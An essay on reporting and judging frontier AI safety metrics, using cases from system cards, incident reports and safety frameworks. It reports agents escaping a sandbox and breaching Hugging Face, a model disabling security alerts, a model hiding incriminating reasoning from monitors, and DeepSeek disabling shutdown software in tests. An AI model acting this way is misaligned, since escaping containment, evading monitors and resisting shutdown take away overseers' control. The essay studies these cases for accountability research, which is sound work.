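# Reporting Frontier AI Safety Metrics to Outsiders and Attributing Them to Developers

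## What developers report about safety, and to whom

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They publish a good deal about safety, including test results, accounts of incidents, and figures on how closely they monitor their own systems. The outside stakeholders who rely on this material include regulators, investors, customers, insurers, researchers, journalists and the general public. Much of it consists of safety metrics, which are numbers or defined grades meant to indicate the risk a system poses or how well its developer manages that risk. Outsiders can seldom repeat the measurement themselves, so they have to judge a figure by what the developer discloses about how it produced the figure.

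### One published number

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Misaligned behaviour is behaviour out of line with what the developer or user intended, such as getting round a restriction or deleting data without permission. The drop in flags may well be good news, but that depends on what OpenAI counted, out of how many, what it compared the result with, and who or what caused the change.

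OpenAI estimated how GPT-6 Astra would behave on the company's own kind of work by replaying past sessions with the model and counting flags. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests, risks and safeguards, lists the exercise as a forecast, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the method behind such simulations. The company takes a de-identified record of a real session and has a different model continue from the same point. The new model eventually runs a command that nobody ran in the original session, so a second language model makes up the reply from a snapshot of the code repository and the recorded commands and responses. OpenAI warns that findings from its researchers' workflows may not carry over to other settings.

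How safe a model appears also depends heavily on the severity threshold the developer chooses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed the figures in *OpenAI 公示 GPT-6.1 Terra 安全测试*. Terra drew 22 flags of severity 3 or above in 48,690 matched tasks, about 0.045%, which was 42% fewer than GPT-6 Sol and 64% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. In milder categories, including data leaks and destructive actions, it drew flags at a higher rate than GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra. In a separate coding test with several agents working alongside one another, Terra took unauthorised actions in 11 of 80 samples, or 13.75%, against 1.25% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The favourable comparison uses older models than the unfavourable ones, so a reader who saw only one of them would form a quite different view of Terra.

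Exposure is the denominator of a failure rate, the amount of use over which a developer counts failures. Nearly 49,000 tasks is a lot of exposure, but 22 flags is a small count. The percentages imply about 38 flags for GPT-6 Sol and about 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If flags arise independently, chance alone will move a count of 22 by four or five in either direction and a count of 38 by about six. The gap between 22 and 61 is therefore far too wide for chance to explain, while the gap between 22 and 38 is probably real, but only by a small margin. The safety overview gives only the ratio for Astra, so even this rough check isn't possible.

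Running the models on matched tasks holds the work fixed. In live use, as OpenAI points out, the users, tasks and settings keep changing, so a lower rate may just mean that the month's work was easier. But inconsistencies in the simulated replies can reveal to a model that the environment is artificial, and models increasingly notice this. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra, discounted its own findings for this reason. The model recognised tests so often, it said in remarks quoted by Transformer, that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way. It isn't obvious, though, whether this makes models look better or worse in tests than they are in production. In one OpenAI study, models that reasoned a great deal about what they were expected to do in a test respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, and the models that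 scored better in the test still tended to do better in production.

OpenAI attributes the drop in flags to improvements ranging from the composition of Astra's pre-training data to its grading during reinforcement learning. In the same overview, OpenAI reports that Astra has become harder to monitor because it has more control over its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before acting) and is less likely to put incriminating information there. To the extent that flags come from monitors reading that reasoning, fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or misbehaviour that left less of a trace. OpenAI adds that the worrying findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they do not cancel the improvement, but they mean that the ratio alone can't show how much of the change OpenAI's safety work produced. Causal attribution requires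 a comparison with what would have happened without that work.

### Learned behaviour and the safeguards around it

Attribution is harder for a frontier model than for ordinary software because engineers don't write the model's behaviour directly. The model is a very large neural network whose numerical settings determine how it turns an input into an output. In pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts those settings over an enormous body of text so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

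Developers choose the text, tasks and graders used to train a model, but they don't write its behaviour directly, so when it surprises them there is no faulty line of code to look up. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models ought to behave. The company trains models towards it and then tests how often they fall short.

OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent applied the instruction to monitoring notifications as well, and disabled security alerts. Presumably nobody at OpenAI had trained for that outcome or thought to test for it. Developers cannot test for every such misreading, because they cannot put a model in every environment it might encounter. They measure behaviour in a limited set of situations and then have to argue that the results carry over to the rest.

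Developers use safeguards, meaning anything that makes harm less likely, such as safety training, filters, monitoring and limits on access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the mix of safeguards changes over a model's life. In the research stage, when the company is least sure how a model behaves, it relies on containment. It trains the model without live internet access, in sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what the model can reach. Then OpenAI's employees start to use the model for practical work, and later the public does. Each step requires a safety review and gives the model more access, so safety depends more on the model's trained dispositions and on controls in the surrounding system.

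A rate of bad outcomes depends on the model, its safeguards and the work people gave it. A safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the model would have done next. A developer with a badly behaved model behind a good filter could report the same low rate as a developer with a well-behaved model.

### From resources to harm

Safety metrics can be placed along a chain that starts with the resources a developer puts into safety, mainly staff and computing power. These resources support activities such as testing, monitoring and review. If the activities work, they change how the system behaves. The amount of harm depends on that behaviour and on what users, attackers and potential victims do.

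Developers can report on any link, but they do so unevenly. On resources, OpenAI says that it monitors all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment "with significant compute cost" but does not give the amount. It discloses more about activities. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company now monitors all its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal Codex use, which amounts to 100% coverage of those categories. The flags per task for Astra and Terra measure system behaviour. For harm, the best-known case of 2026 is the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

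Leading indicators measure conditions that precede harm, such as the share of runs a developer monitors. Lagging indicators count failures or harm that have already occurred. Measures of resources and activities are leading indicators, and counts of breaches are lagging. Measures of system behaviour can be either. Behaviour flagged in a simulation is a leading indicator because nothing has gone wrong outside the test. The same behaviour in live use is an incident, meaning the system acted outside its intended bounds or caused harm. A count of incidents is a lagging indicator, even if every incident was a near miss that could have caused damage but didn't.

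Speed of detection shows how ready a developer is for the next failure, but a live figure is available only after something has failed. OpenAI has published two detection times, both reported by Business Today. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration to reach the live internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September figure is better evidence, although it comes from a single event, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the July attack and already knew what that attack looked like.

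A performance indicator is a metric that readers track over time to judge how well a developer is doing. It usually has to measure something between the developer's safety efforts and the harm they are meant to prevent, because neither is a satisfactory measure alone. A developer controls its spending and monitoring directly, but it can spend a lot on poor tests. Harm is what people ultimately care about, but severe harm is rare, arrives late and depends partly on parties the developer does not control.

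### The documents

Five kinds of document carry most of these metrics.

| Document | Purpose | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Describes one model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release | Researchers, journalists, business customers, regulators |
| Safety framework | States which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold | Regulators, policy researchers, investors |
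| Risk report | Draws together the evidence on models and safeguards at a given date and judges the risk that remains | Regulators, outside reviewers |
| Incident report | Explains one event, its causes and the response | Affected parties, security teams, other developers, regulators |
| Periodic transparency report | Gives figures for a fixed period on use, misuse and enforcement | The public, journalists, legislators |

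System cards contain the most numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training data, internal deployment, safeguards, and biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. It also has a change log, so it helps to note the version when quoting a figure from it.

Safety frameworks contain few results, but they define the levels that developers use when reporting results elsewhere. For example, OpenAI calls Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, a term from its Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve covered safeguards at deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, so most companies still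 rely partly on judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with new laws in California and the EU.

Incident reports vary widely in scale. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, published a separate investigation on the same day. OpenAI then started a series of reports under a new disclosure framework and published the first six in mid-September, as described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Periodic reports are less prominent, though OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a community safety report dated 30 October 2026.

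Safety cases may become a sixth kind of reporting. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration because unforeseen complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

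### What reporting is for

Much of this documentation is recent. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out what a reporting system should achieve. At the time, the AI Incident Database already held more than 2,000 reports of harm from deployed systems, but it did not track near misses or anticipated risks. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal came partly from inside the industry.

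The paper gives three goals for reporting. The first is to show developers and governments how systems fail, which they need to know to prevent failures. The second is to encourage developers to adopt safer practices, since they have more to lose by cutting corners when outside experts can verify their safety claims. The third is to inform regulators, who cannot design sensible rules for a technology they know too little about.

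Kolt and colleagues proposed giving different information to different audiences. Only governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs. Information on risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts, and to other developers that contributed reports of their own. The scheme does not include investors, customers or the general public as recipients. In practice, many of the documents have gone to all of these readers at once, so a single published figure now has to serve conflicting purposes.

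A well-described case is often useful for raising awareness. Another developer can learn much more from an account of the agent that switched off security alerts than from a rate of 0.045%. Reports meant to create incentives need figures that readers can compare across companies and over time, and that change when a developer does better work. A regulator deciding whether to intervene before a release may care most about capability. Astra's Critical grade is valuable for that decision, but it would be the same however careful OpenAI had been.

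The first two goals can also conflict. For METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, researchers had an AI agent search public documents and kept every individual incident that the source described in enough detail. Of the 24 they kept, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The catalogue is a useful record of failures, but ranking companies by it would penalise the one that had described its failures more fully. It is still tempting to read such counts as scores. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer that expects its disclosed incidents to be counted this way has a reason to describe fewer of them, or to look less hard for them.

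## What makes a safety indicator useful

A useful indicator changes when risk, or the developer's handling of risk, changes, and otherwise stays the same. Readers also need it early enough to act on, and the developer must be able to afford it and publish it without helping an attacker. These requirements give nine criteria: validity, reliability, sensitivity to real change, attributability to the developer, comparability across firms and over time, resistance to gaming, timeliness, cost, and safety of disclosure. Safety engineers had worked out most of these before large language models existed, because the accidents they most wanted to prevent were too rare for them to measure safety by counting accidents.

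### What older fields worked out

In 2006, Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Chemical Industries Association published *Developing process safety indicators*, usually called HSG254, for plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Such a plant can run for years without an explosion through luck alone. Under HSG254, a company identifies what could go wrong, lists the controls that prevent it, and gives each important control a leading and a lagging indicator. For maintenance, the lagging indicator might be the number of leaks from failed hoses and valves, and the leading indicator might be the share of safety-critical equipment that passes inspection. If the inspection figures look fine but the hoses keep leaking, the company can tell from the two indicators together, though not from either alone, that it is inspecting the wrong things or inspecting them badly.

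The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, is the standard warning against choosing the wrong safety indicator. An independent panel chaired by James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety at its US refineries. Injury rates mostly reflect everyday accidents such as falls, but BP took their improvement as a sign that the risk of explosions was under control.

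*Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018), a RAND report by Laura Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, requires measures of self-driving car safety to be valid, feasible, reliable and hard to manipulate. Fatal crashes are so rare that a test fleet can't drive enough miles to establish their rate. Developers therefore need leading measures, such as traffic violations and disengagements (occasions when a human driver takes over from the software). Disengagements are easy to count, but a company can lower the count by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous.

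UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first issued in 2020, ties each safety performance indicator to a claim in a safety case. The indicator measures whether the claim still holds, using a threshold that the developer sets in advance. If the claim is that a vehicle detects pedestrians at a certain rate, and field data show a lower rate, the claim is false and the developer has to fix the vehicle or revise the safety case. By this standard, a metric is of little use as a safety indicator if no value it could take would show a claim to be false.

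*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts these ideas to AI. It starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that nobody may exceed. In aviation, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The paper's example for AI is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then sets paired thresholds for a key risk indicator, which measures danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. The tolerance and the risk threshold together determine the required level of control.

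That last step depends on a model of how harm would occur, with a probability for each stage, and for AI most of those probabilities are expert guesses. Developers had thresholds, but in early 2025 Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly set this kind of risk tolerance, which is what gives a threshold its meaning.

### Nine ways to fail

Validity is the extent to which a measure reflects the thing it is supposed to measure. A refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, is supposed to reflect how much harmful material users will get. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, tested that link with a simple correction:

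estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that ask for such content

In a standard test, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of requests involving violence or extremism. But in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions, sexual requests were over seven times as common as violent or extremist ones. Estimated exposure to sexual content was 1.15% of queries, compared with 0.12% for violence, nearly a tenfold difference. These estimates measure only frequency, and one useful answer to an extremist could matter more than a thousand answers containing sexual content.

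Estimating harm from a failure rate requires further assumptions. Yu and colleagues estimate the harm from copyright infringement on a platform with 3.65 million queries a year. They multiply the number of queries by the share that try to get round safeguards (1%), the failure rate (0.6%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (0.2%) and a typical award (about $31,600). Of these figures, only the failure rate comes from a safety test. They offer the result, roughly $10,000 a year, only as an order of magnitude. That caution is right, because the 0.2% comes from dividing the number of US copyright suits by the number of takedown notices.

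*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) identifies six measurement problems in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. The policy defined a catastrophe as devastation directly caused by an AI model. This excluded harm from several models acting together or from a model embedded in a larger system, as well as harm to which a model contributes indirectly. The policy didn't justify the figures in the definition, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Its scale of safety levels had no defined top. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, can't cover every input. No mechanism held the developer responsible if it placed a model at too low a level. The complaint about unjustified figures applies to any numerical threshold, including more recent ones.

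Reliability means that repeated measurements agree. Scores on AI tests can shift with the wording of a prompt, random variation or a new version of the model that does the grading. Yu and colleagues had this problem with their test of how chatbots respond to US teenagers in mental-health scenarios. Their automated grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. In the scenarios involving a suicide attempt with injury, two models gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time and a third 9.7%. Given how often the grader differed from the expert, that gap deserves little weight.

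An indicator lacks sensitivity when scores are already near the best possible value. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful requests in ordinary chat, and no more than 0.02 when the requests come with a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat safeguards). A later model could hardly improve on these rates. AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will use tools to carry out explicitly malicious tasks, leaves more room for improvement, since the same model complied 30% of the time.

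The teenagers' test also shows how a figure can fail on attributability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were the two models with the 12.5% rate, yet Yu and colleagues estimate the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. This is because they put ChatGPT's reach among teenagers at 59% and Claude's at 3%, a nearly 20-fold difference. Per conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol does slightly better. A public-health official would care about the total harm, but it would be a badly misleading measure of the developer's safety work.

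Safety indicators are comparable only if developers define them the same way, but developers use the same words for different things. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared safety frameworks from 2025 and listed a "High" level at both Meta and OpenAI. At Meta, it meant the company would not release the model, while at OpenAI it triggered extra security and safeguards. A reader who saw a model from each company rated High could easily assume the developers had reached the same conclusion.

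Gaming an indicator means improving the number without improving safety. For example, a developer can raise a refusal rate by training on prompts like those in the test, or by making the model refuse harmless requests too. A figure is not timely if it arrives after the decision it should inform. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, so its refusal rates illustrate a method well but are little help to anyone choosing a model in 2026.

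Cost matters because an expensive measure takes resources from the safety work it is meant to assess, and requiring one would burden smaller developers most. Campos and colleagues suggest doing the risk modelling before the final training run, so that only measurement and open-ended red-teaming remain afterwards.

Some details are dangerous to publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta withheld the steps for carrying out each of its threat scenarios, and Anthropic shared its list of worrying weapons-related capabilities only with selected organisations. Secrecy keeps the details from attackers, but it doesn't stop a developer from training its models to do well on its own hidden test, and it makes such training harder for outsiders to notice.

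### Judging developers on what they don't control

Attributability seems like a reason to publish only indicators that the developer controls. Management accounting has a similar rule, the controllability principle, under which companies judge managers only on costs and results they can influence. For example, a factory manager shouldn't lose a bonus because the price of oil went up. Judging managers on luck seems unfair, and it is also expensive because they will want higher pay for bearing the risk.

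The economist Bengt Holmström reached a different conclusion in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). He considered an employer who cannot see how hard someone works and must base pay on what can be observed. Call the result x, some further signal y and the worker's effort a. If the employer is indifferent to risk and the worker dislikes it, the best payment s(x, y) satisfies

1 / u′(s(x, y)) = λ + μ · f_a(x, y | a) / f(x, y | a)

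Here u′ is the value to the worker of a little more money, f is the probability of seeing x and y together at a given level of effort, f_a is how that probability changes as effort rises, and λ and μ are constants. The last fraction measures how strongly a given pair of observations indicates higher effort. Pay should depend on y if, and only if, y changes this fraction once x is known, whether or not the worker controls y.

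A farmer cannot control rainfall, for example, but a decent harvest in a drought is better evidence of hard work than the same harvest in a wet year. Rick Antle and Joel Demski argued in 1988 that accountants should reinterpret controllability this way, by asking whether a measure adds information about a manager's choices given everything else that is known.

A strict controllability rule would exclude incident counts from frontier developers' reports, because the counts depend partly on users and attackers. It would leave only figures such as spending, staffing and monitoring coverage. On Holmström's reasoning, developers should still report incident counts, along with figures that help separate their own effect on the counts from outside influences, such as the number of agent runs and the kinds of work that people gave the agents.

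The result doesn't transfer perfectly, because Holmström's employer knows how effort changes the odds of each outcome, and nobody knows that for safety work on frontier models. His employer also weighs each signal correctly, whereas someone reading a published count may look only at the number. So the argument supports publishing measures that developers only partly control, together with their context, but gives much less support to setting penalties in proportion to them. Customers may want such measures anyway, since a hospital deciding whether to use an agent, for example, cares how often it fails in practice, regardless of who is to blame.

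### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more weight decisions about social programmes place on a number, the more people corrupt it and the activity it measures.

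Goodhart's law can apply to AI even when no one intends to cheat. To discourage behaviour such as deception, xAI has a language model judge the severity of what Grok does during training and lowers the reward accordingly. That may well make Grok more honest. It may also teach Grok to misbehave in ways the judge fails to detect, and if a similar judge then scores the safety test, the result would improve either way.

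This partly supports the view that a bad metric is worse than none. Yu and colleagues warn that strong test results can create a false sense of security, much as BP's injury rates did. Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable parts draw effort away from the rest, so a flat salary may work better. A developer whose reputation depended on refusal rates would have reason to work more on refusals and less on, say, keeping its agents inside their sandboxes.

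People form a view of a developer's safety whether or not they have a number. Without one, they have to rely on the developer's own description, which is harder to check and just as easy to slant. The 1991 result also concerns strong rewards, and a figure published among several others, with its method and no automatic penalty, creates a weaker temptation than a pass mark does. I therefore think most of the danger comes from the pass mark, though a poor number published without its method is still hard to defend.

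### How well grounded the existing tests are

Yu and colleagues' paper, first released in January 2026, is mainly a review of 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The team searched preprints and the leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers that mentioned both a benchmark and a term such as safety, bias, privacy or red-teaming. After filtering the results by hand, they classified the benchmarks in batches until new batches revealed no new kinds of practice, which happened at about 160, and then continued to 210 to make sure. Two team members first classified ten benchmarks to settle the definitions. The whole team then divided up the work, and a second author checked each classification.

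Only 79 of the benchmarks, or 38%, explicitly grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, an external regulation or a societal standard. The other 131 did not explicitly tie terms like "harmful" to any outside standard. This is mostly a problem for comparability, because two such tests may give the same model different scores only because their designers disagreed about harm. Grounding doesn't guarantee validity, though, because a designer can borrow a regulator's definition and still measure it with a poor proxy.

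The review found other weaknesses that bear on validity. In 166 benchmarks the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, and just 36 distinguished between levels of severity. Of those 36, 14 gave a principled reason for the levels. About 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages are approximate. Stopping when no new practices appear is a good way to find the kinds of practice that exist, but it doesn't produce a random sample. The review also covers published benchmarks in general, including many on fairness and privacy, so 38% is not an estimate for the tests in frontier developers' system cards.

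### Four indicators compared

The ratings below are judgements about simple versions of four indicators that a developer might publish.

| Criterion | Refusal rate on a fixed test | Number of incidents | Share of agent runs monitored | Safety headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Weak: limited to the test's requests | Fair: real failures, but only those noticed | Fair: coverage without quality | Weak: staff may do poor or irrelevant work |
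| Reliability | Fair: varies with grader and wording | Weak: staff must decide what counts | Strong, given clear definitions | Fair: job boundaries are vague |
| Sensitivity | Weak near 100% | Weak if incidents are rare | Weak once at 100% | Weak: better work leaves it unchanged |
| Attributability | Fair: general capability may also move it | Weak: users and attackers matter | Strong: the developer decides | Strong: the developer decides |
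| Comparability | Fair, if firms share the test | Weak: usage and definitions differ | Fair: depth of monitoring differs | Weak: firms define safety work differently |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak: train on similar prompts | Weak: look less hard | Fair: shallow checks count in full | Weak: relabel existing staff |
| Timeliness | Strong: available before release | Weak: follows the failure | Strong: available continuously | Fair: any effect comes later |
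| Cost | Strong: cheap to run | Fair: investigations take time | Weak: heavy use of computing power | Strong: already in company records |
| Safety of disclosure | Strong: prompts can stay private | Fair: details may help attackers | Fair: may reveal gaps | Strong: little an attacker could use |

Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because strong ratings on other criteria can't make up for very low validity. The incident count has no strong ratings, yet it is the only one of the four indicators that records things going wrong outside a test. Headcount has three, for being controllable, inexpensive and harmless to publish, but it is probably the least informative about risk.

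Some of the weaknesses can be fixed. Dividing incidents by agent runs and publishing a definition of "incident" would make the figures easier to compare. Pairing the incident rate with monitoring coverage, as HSG254 would suggest, makes the rate easier to interpret. If both rise, the developer may only be noticing more incidents. If coverage holds steady at a high level and the incident rate falls, it is more plausible that safety has improved, although the agents' work may also have become easier.

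### xAI's numerical limits

In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, set two conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK had to be below 1 in 2. xAI (2025) kept both limits in an updated framework that December. They lapsed on 30 June 2026, when a version without them took effect.

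The restricted queries came from an internal benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. If a model answered 5% of them and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting an answer. Attempts are not independent, since a filter that detects a topic will usually block a rewording too, so the true chance could be far lower. It could also be higher for someone skilled at jailbreaks. The limit is hard to interpret without an account of the attacker, and the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied either limit to a threat scenario or particular safeguards.

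Outsiders also had trouble finding out whether xAI met it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, pointed out that the company hadn't said. In the Grok 4.20 card of April 2026, xAI reports only that an input filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge. That could describe a refusal rate of 99.9% or one of 94%, which would breach the limit.

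In MASK, testers give a model a reason to lie and record its answer. They then ask about the same matter in neutral settings to find out what it believes, and compare the two. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI counts a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer explicitly contradicts them. A model that evades the question or has no settled belief therefore scores as more honest. The limit was also undemanding, since Grok 4, xAI's main model when it set the limit, already passed with a rate of 0.43.

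Some models did not pass. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a summary of that model for cloud customers, gives a dishonesty rate of 0.47 with reasoning switched on and 0.63 with it off, so the model passed only with reasoning on. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a programming model. xAI released it anyway, arguing that the result raised no serious concern because few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. The framework made no exception for coding models, as the LessWrong post observed.

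Grok 4.20 had a lower rate, 0.27, but xAI measured it on a modified version of MASK and doesn't state in the card whether it retested Grok 4 on that version. xAI suggests that the improvement may come from better instruction-following. With a system prompt that encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of audit scenarios, against 16% for Grok 4, and xAI gives a similar explanation for that increase. Better instruction-following may therefore have improved the MASK rate, the only one of the two metrics with a limit, while making the audit result worse. xAI also reports no MASK score for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode, because the test interferes with the instructions to each agent.

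Later model cards make a trend even harder to follow. xAI issued the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* under the name SpaceXAI, and the card lists the honesty test as "MASK-Rectified". In August 2026, xAI corrected the MASK result it had published for Grok 4.6.

These were poor indicators by most of the nine criteria, and the LessWrong post called the thresholds "near-meaningless". Still, the MASK limit let an outsider with no special access show that xAI had released a model that broke its own rule. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, and refers to risk tiers, safety margins and an overall judgement of the evidence. It gives no number for any of them, so an outsider could not repeat that check today.

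## Test results with and without safeguards

The two limits that xAI dropped covered what got past Grok's safeguards and how often Grok lied. Neither covered what Grok could do for someone who had bypassed every safeguard. System cards contain all three kinds of result, and a reassuring result of one kind may be irrelevant to the others.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best when no safeguards limit it. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do when it could act in several ways. A safeguard test measures how often the safeguards work when someone tries to defeat them.

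In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes three common ways to assess capability. The least demanding is to compare a new model's scores with those of an earlier model that the developer has already assessed. Testers can also check for a skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think an attacker would need to cause serious harm. The most demanding is to simulate much of the threat, for example by having novices attempt a harmless substitute for the steps of making a weapon and measuring how much more often they succeed with the model's help.

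Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, places the model at CB-1, which covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, but not at CB-2, which covers novel ones. Anthropic based this judgement partly on the model's only modest differences from Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to fall short of CB-2. OpenAI's Critical grade for Astra in cybersecurity is also a capability result.

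In one propensity test, OpenAI checked whether GPT-6.1 Terra took unauthorised actions while working alongside other agents. Anthropic's main propensity test is an automated behavioural audit. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that it has roughly 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model has the best scores to date on this audit and is much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. "Much less likely" could describe a fall from 10% to 2% or from 0.1% to 0.02%, so a customer deciding what to let the model do would also need the rates.

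A model's propensities can depend heavily on what it has been told. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes tests by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the rate was 2%. A developer that published only one of these results would mislead readers about the model, even though both are correct.

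Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5 in safeguard testing. That is only reassuring to the extent that people searched thoroughly. xAI's violation rate for Grok 4.20 under jailbreaks is more precise, but it also covers only the jailbreaks xAI tried.

Test results for a model can differ from those for the product built on it. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared. But Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the product may block more requests than the model refuses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends testing both the bare model and the whole system for this reason.

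The choice matters even more when a developer releases a model's weights, the numerical values that let anyone run the model on their own machine. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports on 2025 tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. With publicly known jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for US models. The centre ran DeepSeek's models from their weights, without any filters that DeepSeek's own service might add. The results may therefore overstate the risk from that service, but this is the right test for downloaded models, because their users need not add filters.

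### The proposal to publish both

Bowen, Dombrowski and two colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that developers should report a model's dangerous capabilities as measured before they apply safeguards, and its refusals as measured afterwards. They point out that safeguards can fail. Attackers find new jailbreaks, customers can sometimes remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data), and thieves could steal the weights. The result before safeguards gives some idea of how dangerous the model would then be.

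The test result with safeguards is useful even for a harmless model. If a model doesn't refuse questions about chemical weapons but answers them poorly, it may be safe to release. Its developer has still learned that the same refusal training could fail on a more knowledgeable successor. If a highly capable model refuses reliably, its developer might reasonably offer it through a monitored service while keeping the weights secret.

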